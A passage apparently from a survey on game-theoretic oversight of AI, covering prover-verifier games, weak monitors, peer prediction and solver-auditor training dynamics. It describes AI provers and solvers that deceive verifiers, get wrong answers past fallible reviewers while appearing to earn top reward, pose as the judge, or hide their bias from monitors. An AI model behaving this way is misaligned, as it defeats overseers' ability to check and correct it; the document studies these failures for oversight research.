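| Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| No | No | Yes | Opposed |

Suppose the question is whether a billing program drops any invoices. If it does, the prover gains by pointing to a dropped invoice, and the verifier gains by looking at it. If it doesn't, the prover gains by pointing to the invoice that looks most suspicious, and the verifier gains by finding that the invoice is fine. The verifier has to check the evidence because it can't tell which case applies until it does.

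A good outcome has two properties. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Anil and colleagues found that reaching such an outcome depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies and see the question:

- If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can adopt the strategy of always giving that question's right answer. It then has no need to learn how to check anything.
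- If the prover commits first, it does best by sending nothing informative. Suppose half the answers are yes. An uninformed verifier says yes with probability 0.5, which costs the prover −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, per question. Informative messages would remove this cost when the answer is yes, but when the answer is no they would push the probability of a yes towards zero, where the cost grows without limit.
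- If both choose at once, before seeing the question, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for the verifier to ignore the prover.
- If the verifier commits first and sees the question only afterwards, every equilibrium is complete and sound.

The last arrangement is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a strategy knowing that the follower will make its best response. If the verifier commits to a rule that no false proof can satisfy, the prover can do no better than supply real proofs. The theorem assumes that the verifier can implement such a rule.

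Anil and colleagues trained the two players in alternation because computing the follower's best response takes a lot of computation. Alternating is closer to having both players choose at the same time. In one task, each image contained a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover that received the same reward as the verifier on every question. They then froze both verifiers and trained the provers further to make the verifiers answer yes.

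Both verifiers still accepted every true claim. The verifier from the mixed game rejected almost every false claim, while the one from the shared game accepted them all. (The paper reports the latter result as zero precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision, so the figure seems to be the share of false claims rejected.) This is strong evidence that a shared reward can produce a verifier that accepts its partner's claims without checking them. However, the task was very simple, and a suitable checking rule was easy to find.

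### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if people can check it easily. When they trained a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

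Their game has three roles, and a single model plays both provers under different prompts.

| Role | Earns reward for |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| Helpful prover | Correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing |
| Sneaky prover | Incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing |

The helpful prover and the verifier therefore have a common interest, while the sneaky prover competes with the verifier. Each round of training has two steps:

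1. A new verifier learns from correct and incorrect solutions by the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover starts again from its original weights and learns to earn reward from the new verifier, in both roles.

Only the verifier's training examples change from round to round. Including solutions from earlier provers makes old tricks less likely to work again.

When the verifier commits first, the theory gives a result similar to that of Anil and colleagues. It requires that a solution that suits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The reward that worked best in practice broke this rule. It gave −1 to any solution whose verifier score was below the average for that problem and role. If the score was above average, the prover gained the amount above average when the solution suited its role and lost that amount when it didn't. A helpful prover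 therefore lost only 0.4 for a wrong solution that scored 0.4 above average, but lost 1 for a correct solution that scored below average.

A reward that followed the theory more closely made training worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise errors.

With the preferred reward, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to fool the verifier. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as legible as the starting model's and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax.

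Training against a small network also helped people, which is encouraging. Contractors judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. Another pilot with similar flaws tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. Verifiers trained against this prover became harder to fool, but people became no better at judging its solutions.

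The method worked similarly for verifiers with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training compute. At 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the provers were weak. With equal compute, the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. Poor training settings might also explain both failures.

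People make mistakes even when a solution is easy to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that each extra check protects against false claims but adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects a claim after one failure, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of passing ten checks, even when the model answers every question adequately.

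The game by Kirchner and colleagues also needs an answer key, both to train the verifier and to judge whether each prover's solution fits its role. Developers without a key for their billing program would have to train on tasks that have one and hope that legibility carried over. The experiments used a single mathematics dataset and did not test whether legibility carries over to other tasks.

### Separating the solver from the translator

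Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find an answer and another explain it legibly. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They put the legibility tax in the earlier work at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

A solver is first trained to give correct answers and then frozen. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a weaker verifier and plays two roles. The faithful translator earns reward for a convincing solution that keeps the solver's answer. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and earns reward for a convincing solution that reaches a different answer. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

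The equilibrium theorem again has the verifier commit first. An equilibrium then guarantees three things, and any system with all three is an equilibrium:

- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer;
- the verifier accepts the faithful translation whenever its answer is correct;
- the verifier rejects every solution with an incorrect answer.

Unlike the earlier theorem, this one allows the solver to make mistakes. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator is rewarded for defending the wrong answer and competes with the verifier, just like the sneaky translator. The reward Kim and Lee used in training instead deducts points when the verifier gives a wrong answer an above-average score.

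The solver and translator started as a 7-billion-parameter model, and the verifier as a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be close to the solver's. The comparison with the ordinary game probably makes the benefit look too large, because the prover in that game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of that prover's low accuracy.

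They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. In the example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator showed that 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it calculated the 126 and then gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator also calculated 126 but gave that as its answer. Training had shortened the correct solution by removing the line that would have distinguished it from the wrong one. One example is weak evidence about the rest, but the verifier may have been judging the final answer more than the argument.

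### Coupled rewards for two biased agents

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study rewards that can be set without knowing the correct answers. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested players produce an outcome the designer wants. Here, the designer does not know the AI agents' preferences or capabilities. The "preferences" can be whatever training has reinforced, or just a compact description of consistent behaviour.

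The examples reduce each task to choosing a number. The right number is θ, which the agent sees but the human does not. If the agent chooses a, the human loses (a − θ)². An agent with bias b loses (a − θ − b)², so it would rather choose θ + b.

In one example, two agents each choose an action, and the human wants both actions to equal θ. The designer doesn't know the agents' biases, b₁ and b₂, but knows that they lie on a curve b₂ = f(b₁). The curve slopes downwards through the origin, so the two biases always have opposite signs. The rewards are coupled, meaning each agent's reward depends on the difference between the actions, D = a₂ − a₁.

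The simplest such curve is b₂ = −b₁. In this case, the paper's formulas reduce to the same penalty for both agents,

½(1/η − 1)D²,

where η is a small positive number set by the designer. Suppose the biases are 0.2 and −0.2. Without the penalty, the agents choose θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2, and the human loses 0.04 on each, or 0.08 in total. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5D². The agents then choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02, and the human's loss falls to 0.0008. A smaller η brings it closer to zero. Both agents gain by agreeing, and because their biases pull equally hard in opposite directions, they meet near the right action.

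Other curves need more complicated rewards because the agents' biases no longer balance. In equilibrium, D/η always equals the difference between the biases, b₂ − b₁. This difference and the curve together determine both biases, and the rewards are shaped to cancel them.

The method depends heavily on knowing the curve that the agents' biases lie on. If both agents in the example had a bias of 0.2, each would choose θ + 0.2. They would face no penalty because they agreed, but the human would still lose 0.08. This could easily happen with two copies of the same model. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a known curve and leave open which rewards would be best in that case.

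### How much authority to give a weak monitor

The paper also considers a weak monitor that supervises a strong actor. Here θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The actor sees θ, but the monitor does not. The monitor does see the actor's bias b, for example by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its action. The monitor also has a bias of its own, w, and would like the action to be θ + w. The human can give it one of three kinds of authority:

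- **Approval:** the monitor either lets the actor do as it likes or imposes a default action of 0.5.
- **Delegation:** the monitor decides which actions the actor may choose from.
- **Rewards:** the monitor sets the actor's reward for each action.

Each kind gives the monitor more control than the one before, which lets it correct more of the actor's bias but also add more of its own.

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's bias is either 0.3 or 0. Under approval, the monitor lets either actor proceed, because it would lose about 0.093 by imposing the default and loses at most 0.04 by approving. The human loses 0.3² = 0.09 with the biased actor and nothing with the unbiased one.

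Under delegation, the monitor forbids the biased actor from choosing anything above 0.9, which reduces the human's loss to about 0.063. But the monitor prefers higher actions, so it also interferes with the unbiased actor by forbidding anything below 0.2, and the human loses about 0.003. When the monitor sets rewards, it gets either actor to choose θ + 0.1, and the human loses 0.1² = 0.01.

If p is the probability that the actor is biased, the human's expected losses are as follows.

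| Monitor's authority | Actor's bias is 0.3 | Actor's bias is 0 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09p |
| Delegation | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.0027 + 0.0607p |
| Rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Approval is best when p is below about 9%, delegation when it is between about 9% and 12%, and rewards when it is higher. When p is low, the actor is probably unbiased and needs little correction, so the monitor's own bias would do more harm than good. A less biased monitor makes rewards worthwhile at a lower p. If p is 5%, the human's loss is 0.0045 under approval and 0.01 if this monitor sets rewards, but it would be only 0.0025 if a monitor with a bias of 0.05 set them.

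Even without knowing the monitor's bias, the human can do better still by having the monitor choose from a limited menu of reward schedules. Each schedule corresponds to a claim about the actor's bias and cancels a bias of that size. On its own, this would give the monitor a reason to lie. If the actor's bias is 0.3, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would claim that the actor's bias is 0.2, because that would leave the actor with a bias of 0.1, the same as the monitor's.

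To prevent this, each schedule also allows two extreme actions, say 1.8 and −0.8. Their rewards are set so that the actor takes one only if the monitor has misstated the actor's bias. After the false claim of 0.2, the actor would choose 1.8 whenever θ was above 0.9, so the monitor's expected loss would be about 0.056, compared with 0.01 for telling the truth. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the human needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. If the extreme actions are extreme enough, the monitor always does best by choosing the schedule for the actor's true bias, and the actor chooses θ.

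This result relies on the monitor measuring the actor's bias perfectly. If an honest monitor misread a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the actor would take the same extreme actions, and the human would lose about 0.081, almost as much as the 0.09 lost by leaving the actor alone. A strong actor that could hide its bias would cause the same problem.

The quadratic model leaves out much more, and Bergemann and colleagues call it oversimplified. It treats every error as a distance along a line, so a small error does little harm, but one wrong line of code in a billing program can be very costly. It assumes the actor sees the right action and responds perfectly to its rewards, while training only approximates this. It also covers a single decision, whereas AI agents take long sequences of actions and a designer may change the rules along the way. The thresholds of 9% and 12% illustrate the trade-off but don't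 apply directly to real monitors.

### Peer scoring

If nobody can observe an agent's bias or check its answer, the designer can still compare its report with other agents' reports. Peer scoring rewards an agent for how well its report predicts theirs.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a state θ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If θ = 1, both agents see a signal H. If θ = 0, one agent, chosen at random with equal probability, sees H and the other sees L. An agent that sees H should therefore think there is a 2/3 chance that the other also saw H. An agent that sees L knows that the other saw H. The human wants both agents to take action 1 if θ = 1 and action 0 otherwise, but the agents always prefer action 1.

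The designer asks for their signals and scores each report as follows.

| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent earns 2/9 more in expectation by reporting honestly, whichever signal it has seen. An agent that has seen H expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L. An agent that has seen L gets 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. The rest of the reward cancels the agents' preference for action 1 and imposes an unlimited penalty for any action other than the one the human wants, given the reports.

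In the general theorem, this method can make any feasible plan an equilibrium. It requires that agents with different private information or preferences have different beliefs about one another, and that the designer know what those beliefs would be. It also requires rewards as large as necessary, which is more realistic for AI systems than for employees because increasing a reward in a training program costs no money.

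Honesty may not be the only equilibrium, however. In the example, one agent could always report H and the other always L. Neither would gain by changing its report, but both would always take action 0, which is wrong half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a related method that does not require the designer to know the agents' beliefs. Several language models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) is to give its answer, before and after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source earns

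ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses about 0.69. The expert earns a separate score for accurate predictions. Participants take turns as source and target, and nobody decides whether any answer is correct.

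The method assumes that informative answers help predict other answers. For example, someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Qiu and colleagues use an existing theorem showing that if players share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any player a higher expected payoff.

They extend this to players with different prior beliefs, provided that the participants and experts are numerous and come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with at most a small gain ε from deviating. With probability 1 − δ, this holds if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

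(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. K combines a limit on how much one answer can reveal about another with a limit on how far the players' beliefs differ. With K = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 of each. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this theorem does not explain its success.

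For that experiment, the researchers combined 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and removed the answer key from training. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

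In separate tests, the researchers prompted copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. Direct judgement did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and still worked well when they were over 100 times its size. It also improved with more participants and more experts.

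The finding is surprising because most forms of oversight become less reliable as the gap widens. In peer prediction, the weak model only has to predict what another participant will say, not decide whether it is true. A small expert may also learn more from an informative answer than a large one that could already predict the target well. If so, the benefit comes from the expert's ignorance, and the result may not hold for experts too weak to understand the answers.

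These experiments gave a model little opportunity to learn to exploit the scores. The deceptive participants followed a prompt, and the training used a fixed set of answers collected in advance. A model that could keep trying new answers might find ones that raise the expert's predictions without being true. The score can also reward a shared mistake, since repeating an error that most participants make helps predict their answers. The theorems consider only one participant deviating at a time, and Qiu and colleagues say deception by several participants together needs further research.

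## Why competition with a smarter model can fail to settle

Most of the guarantees described so far show that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it in training. Researchers tend to call failed training unstable, but the word covers three different failures. The players may cycle, each undoing the other's latest gain. One player may win so completely that the loser learns nothing from its defeats. Or training may settle where the model reliably fools the overseer, which is technically stable but a bad result. Fixing one of these failures can cause another, so it matters which one has happened.

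### Circling around the equilibrium

Suppose the overseer sets a number x and the model sets a number y. The overseer tries to minimize the product xy, and the model tries to maximize it. If y is positive, the overseer lowers x. Once x is negative, the model lowers y, and once y is negative, the overseer raises x again. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

In training, each player takes a small step in the direction that improves its own payoff. With step size η, the steps are

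new x = x − ηy and new y = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding the two update equations shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show why ordinary gradient training fails in such games. The table follows the players from x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.1 and compares them with two players who both gain when xy rises.

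| Step | Opposed: x, y | Squared distance from equilibrium | Shared: x, y | Shared reward xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0.1 | 1.01 | 1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.99, 0.2 | 1.020 | 1.01, 0.2 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 0.97, 0.299 | 1.030 | 1.03, 0.301 | 0.310 |

The opposed players take about 63 steps to go once around the equilibrium and end up about 37% farther from it. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't bring the players closer. With infinitely small steps they would follow a closed orbit, which *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes for this game. Gidel and colleagues show that if the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, they stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never reach it. The players with a shared reward climb steadily, and if neither number can exceed 1, they stop when both reach 1.

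Real rewards often fall between these two cases. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits the local behaviour of any smooth game into a potential part, which makes the players climb a common function, and a rotating part, which makes them circle. If the overseer earns a·xy and the model earns b·xy, the potential part has strength (a + b)/2 and the rotating part (a − b)/2. Shared rewards (a = b = 1) leave only the potential part, and opposed rewards (a = −1, b = 1) leave only the rotating part. If the model gains half of what the overseer loses (a = −1, b = 0.5), the strengths are 0.25 and 0.75 in magnitude. The players still circle, on an ellipse, so softening the conflict may not make them settle.

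Opposed payoffs do not always cause circling, however. Balduzzi and colleagues give a zero-sum game in which one player controls x and wants x² + y² to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. Neither player's best move depends on what the other does, so they do not circle. Circling requires each player to react to the other, as an overseer must when deciding where to look for a hidden defect.

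The same thing happens when players choose between options at random. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning methods called "follow the regularised leader". Each player favours the options that would have earned the most so far, while a term called a regulariser keeps it from committing to one too early. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every option some probability, almost every pair of learners keeps returning close to its starting point. The earlier game, in which a defect is hidden in part A or part B, is of this type. The result assumes that players learn continuously. It holds for any regulariser and still holds when a player's payoffs are rescaled, so doubling all of the overseer's rewards would not stop the cycling.

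Even so, each player does about as well on average as it could have with any fixed strategy, so its average reward does not show the circling. Balduzzi and colleagues note the related problem that developers have no single objective by which to measure progress.

*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2020) extended the negative result beyond zero-sum games. Under the same family of methods, an equilibrium can be stable and attract the players only if every player has a single best response. An equilibrium in which the overseer inspects at random never meets this condition, because the overseer must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting to be willing to randomize. There is also no general shortcut to other kinds of equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that even a central program cannot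 compute equilibria efficiently in general, so simple learning rules cannot be expected to reach them quickly.

### When one side wins every time

The best-studied case of lost learning signal comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator makes fake images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police, who improve by competing. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can produce realistic images but are notoriously hard to train.

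GAN training can cycle without settling. In an example from *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), the real data are three points spaced evenly around a circle. The generator also has three points to place, so it could match the data exactly. But if it starts with all three in one place and both networks always play their best response, the discriminator gives higher scores to the real points that the generator has left uncovered, and the generator moves all three of its points to one of those. This repeats, so the generator never spreads its points out.

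Training can also stall when the discriminator is much better than the generator. Let D be the probability the discriminator assigns to a fake image being real. The original generator learns by minimizing log(1 − D). The gradient of this loss with respect to the log-odds of D has size D, so an evenly matched discriminator, with D = 0.5, gives the generator a useful signal. If the discriminator is much better and D is 0.001, the signal is also 0.001 and the generator hardly learns. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested maximizing log D instead, which gives a signal of 1 − D, or 0.999 in the same case.

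Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why this does not solve the problem. They froze a generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through its training data and trained a new discriminator against each version. The discriminator's error quickly fell to almost zero every time, even when the generated images were very good. Real and generated images occupy very thin slices of the space of possible images, so a perfect discriminator usually exists. Its output is also constant around almost every image, so no small change to a fake makes it look more real.

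If the discriminator is within ε of this perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original objective is less than Mε/(1 − ε), where M is an upper bound on how strongly the generator's images respond to its weights. With ε = 0.01, this limit is about 1% of M. Under the alternative objective, Arjovsky and Bottou found that the updates became very unstable. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, likewise reports that changing the objective relieves the loss of signal but causes more oscillation.

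Training therefore works best when the two networks are roughly matched. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn of the opposite imbalance, in which the generator trains for too long against an unchanging discriminator and may produce the same few images over and over.

An overseer competing with a smarter model will probably lose. When training compares a group of attempts, as in the earlier experiment with 16 pieces of advice per step, the overseer learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If an AI overseer catches the model once in 100 inspections, all 16 inspections in a group will fail about 85% of the time, and the overseer can't tell which came closest. The model learns nothing from these groups either, because it would have won whatever it did. If each side won half the time, fewer than one group in 10,000 would be wasted.

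### The solver–auditor game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the overseer's incentives in the game. It borrows from the economics of law enforcement, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the risk of punishment. A solver answers a question and either behaves or misbehaves, for example by giving a persuasive answer without good grounds. An auditor decides whether to send the answer to a reviewer, who in the basic game is never wrong. The solver and auditor are both models in training, and "incentive" means only that the training signal makes some behaviour more likely.

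The payoffs are as follows:

- The solver earns r_A unless an audit finds misbehaviour, in which case it earns r_M.
- Misbehaving brings the solver an extra gain Ω, whether or not anyone catches it. This stands for habits that ordinary training rewards, such as sounding sure when unsure.
- The auditor earns r_catch for catching misbehaviour, loses r_fp for auditing a good answer, and pays r_audit for every audit.

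Let p_align be the probability that the solver behaves and p_audit the probability of an audit. Misbehaving brings in Ω but puts r_A − r_M at risk whenever there is an audit, so the solver's advantage from behaving is

p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

An audit earns r_catch with probability 1 − p_align and loses r_fp with probability p_align, so the auditor's advantage from auditing is

r_catch − r_audit − p_align(r_catch + r_fp).

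Suppose r_A = 1, r_M = −1, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.5, r_audit = 0.2 and Ω = 0.5. In every cell of the next table, one player gains by switching.

| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Solver misbehaves | Auditor gains 0.8 by auditing | Solver gains 1.5 by behaving |
| Solver behaves | Solver gains 0.5 by misbehaving | Auditor gains 0.7 by not auditing |

The players chase each other around the four cells, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues show that this is true whenever Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, a catch pays more than an audit costs, and auditing a good answer loses money. The only equilibrium has both players choosing at random, with each player's probability set so that the other is indifferent:

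p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) = 0.8/1.5, or about 53%;

p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M) = 0.5/2, or 25%.

Agarwal and colleagues say that this equilibrium is not, in general, a stable attractor. The two formulas for the players' advantages imply that if each player adjusts its probability smoothly in proportion to its advantage, the two probabilities circle the equilibrium. For example, if the solver starts at 70% good behaviour and the auditor at 25% audits, the auditor finds little to catch and audits less. The solver's good behaviour then falls to about 37% before more frequent audits bring it back to 70%. Over the cycle, the audit rate swings between about 11% and 39%.

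Another problem is that the solver's rate of good behaviour at equilibrium depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 5 would increase good behaviour from 53% to about 87%. Making the solver's penalty harsher, by lowering r_M from −1 to −3, leaves good behaviour at 53% because the auditor halves its audit rate to 12.5%. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

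The penalty still has to be large enough to deter misbehavior. If the gain from misbehaving rises to 2, even auditing every time leaves the solver indifferent. Above 2, the solver always misbehaves and the auditor always catches it. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium of fixed choices and the two no longer circle.

Agarwal and colleagues do not say how the gain depends on the solver's ability, but a smarter model may have more to gain, since it can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss. If so, a penalty that deterred one model might not deter a smarter successor.

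### When the reviewer can be fooled

A smarter model may also get bad answers past the reviewer. In an extension of the game, Agarwal and colleagues let the reviewer catch misbehaviour with probability κ_tp and wrongly condemn good answers with probability κ_fp. If the solver makes no unintended mistakes, its advantage from behaving becomes

p_audit(κ_tp − κ_fp)(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

The auditor now earns r_catch when the reviewer condemns an answer and loses r_fp when the reviewer clears it, even if the answer was bad. With the same payoffs as before and κ_fp = 0.1, the formulas give the following results.

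| Share of bad answers the reviewer catches | Solver's advantage from behaving, if always audited | Auditor's advantage from auditing, if the solver always misbehaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.65 | The players circle a point with 54% good behaviour and 31% audits |
| 40% | 0.1 | −0.10 | The solver misbehaves and nobody audits |
| 30% | −0.1 | −0.25 | The solver misbehaves and nobody audits |

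Once the reviewer catches fewer than about 47% of bad answers, auditing never raises the auditor's expected reward. At a 40% catch rate, regular audits would still deter the solver, but the auditor has no reason to carry them out. Each player then has a single best response, so learners move toward bad answers with no audits and stay there. The solver receives a reward of 1.5 per answer, the most the game allows, and a developer watching that reward would see no sign of a problem.

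This can happen even if the rewards stay the same, because it is enough for the solver to write more convincing wrong answers. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained without a critic similarly learned to pose as the judge. Agarwal and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF can make people more likely to approve wrong answers, including on programming tasks.

### Remedies and their conditions

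Players whose strategies circle an equilibrium may still be close to it on average. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) gives the classical result that in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more its best fixed strategy would have earned in total, and the error is at most the larger of the two regrets divided by the number of rounds. If neither player's regret exceeds 100 over 10,000 rounds, neither could gain more than 0.01 per round by switching from its average strategy. Christiano's advice to train the evaluator Eva against all of Arthur's past strategies relies on a similar idea.

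Averaging fails if the players spiral outwards. Gidel and colleagues show that in the xy game, the average converges when the players take turns but diverges when they move at the same time. In games that are not zero-sum, averages of joint play approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one option. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of options that are always worse for a player than some alternative. Even when the average converges, it may be undesirable. In the basic solver–auditor game, averaging over an orbit steadies the result at 53% good behaviour but doesn't make the solver more reliable.

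Gidel and colleagues also tested extrapolation, in which the players compute where their next steps would land, measure the slopes there, and use them to step from their original positions. In the xy game, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the players converge for any step size η below 1. With η = 0.1, they halve their distance in about 140 steps. On a standard image dataset, methods using extrapolation and averaging improved two measures of GAN quality by 4–6%. Extrapolation needs the slopes of both players' payoffs, which developers can compute for an AI overseer but not for a person.

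Regularisation can stop the circling by penalising players for moving too far from zero. If each player in the xy game is penalised by (c/2) times the square of its own number, each step multiplies the squared distance from zero by (1 − ηc)² + η². With η = 0.1 and c = 0.2, this factor is about 0.97, so the players spiral inwards. They do so for any step size below 2c/(1 + c²), which is about 0.38 when c = 0.2.

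This is consistent with Mertikopoulos and colleagues, whose players keep circling no matter which regulariser they use. Their regulariser has a fixed weight against a player's total past payoffs, so its influence fades as payoffs accumulate, while a penalty applied in every round keeps its strength. But a lasting penalty changes the game and usually moves the equilibrium. In the solver–auditor game, if players were penalised for straying from 50% with c = 0.2, they would settle at about 57% good behaviour and 26% audits.

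Another option is to let one side adapt faster. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that a GAN converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum before each small change to the generator, assuming networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, they proposed several discriminator steps per generator step and found that one was enough. Speed alone does not help in the xy game, where a faster player only stretches the circle. In a real GAN, a discriminator that gets too far ahead leaves the generator without a training signal. In oversight, the overseer should presumably adapt faster, so that the model cannot exploit an old weakness for long. People cannot relearn how to judge answers after every update, so developers would have to slow the model's training or use an AI overseer.

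Circling also stops if the overseer no longer reacts to the solver. If a developer fixes the audit rate in the basic game at 30%, the solver's advantage from behaving is 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it learns to always behave. An auditor following its own rewards would then stop auditing, so the developer has to enforce the rate. As with the earlier audits for the billing defect, a larger penalty would allow a lower audit rate.

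Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol in which an auditor flags suspicious answers and a judge reviews all the flagged answers plus a random share of the rest. If the judge finds a fault that the auditor missed, both solver and auditor can lose reward, which discourages the auditor from staying silent. Random review guarantees that some errors reach the judge, but it deters misbehaviour only if the judge recognises those errors and the penalty is large relative to the gain from misbehaving. Deterrence also fails if the auditor flags good answers so much more often than bad ones that behaving well becomes riskier for the solver than misbehaving.

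### Changing the rewards during training

The best outcome for the developer is a solver that behaves and an auditor that rarely has to act, but this is not an equilibrium of the game. Agarwal and colleagues try to keep the players near this outcome by changing their rewards during training. Models adjust gradually, so new rewards might take effect before the old ones have moved the players away from it.

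In their experiment, the solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. A controller chose one of eight reward tables, each model trained on it for 75 steps, and the researchers scored the pair on tasks with known tests. A correct program that passed without a false alarm scored 1, a caught bug 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected bug −1. The controller used these scores to choose the next table, favouring tables that had recently led to high scores and sometimes trying others.

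The next table shows hallucination rates, which Agarwal and colleagues define as the share of all responses, including abstentions, that are wrong programs. LiveCodeBench is a separate set of programming-contest problems.

| Training | Validation tasks | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | – |
| Both, with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Both, with the default table throughout | 59.8% | – |
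| Both, with changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |

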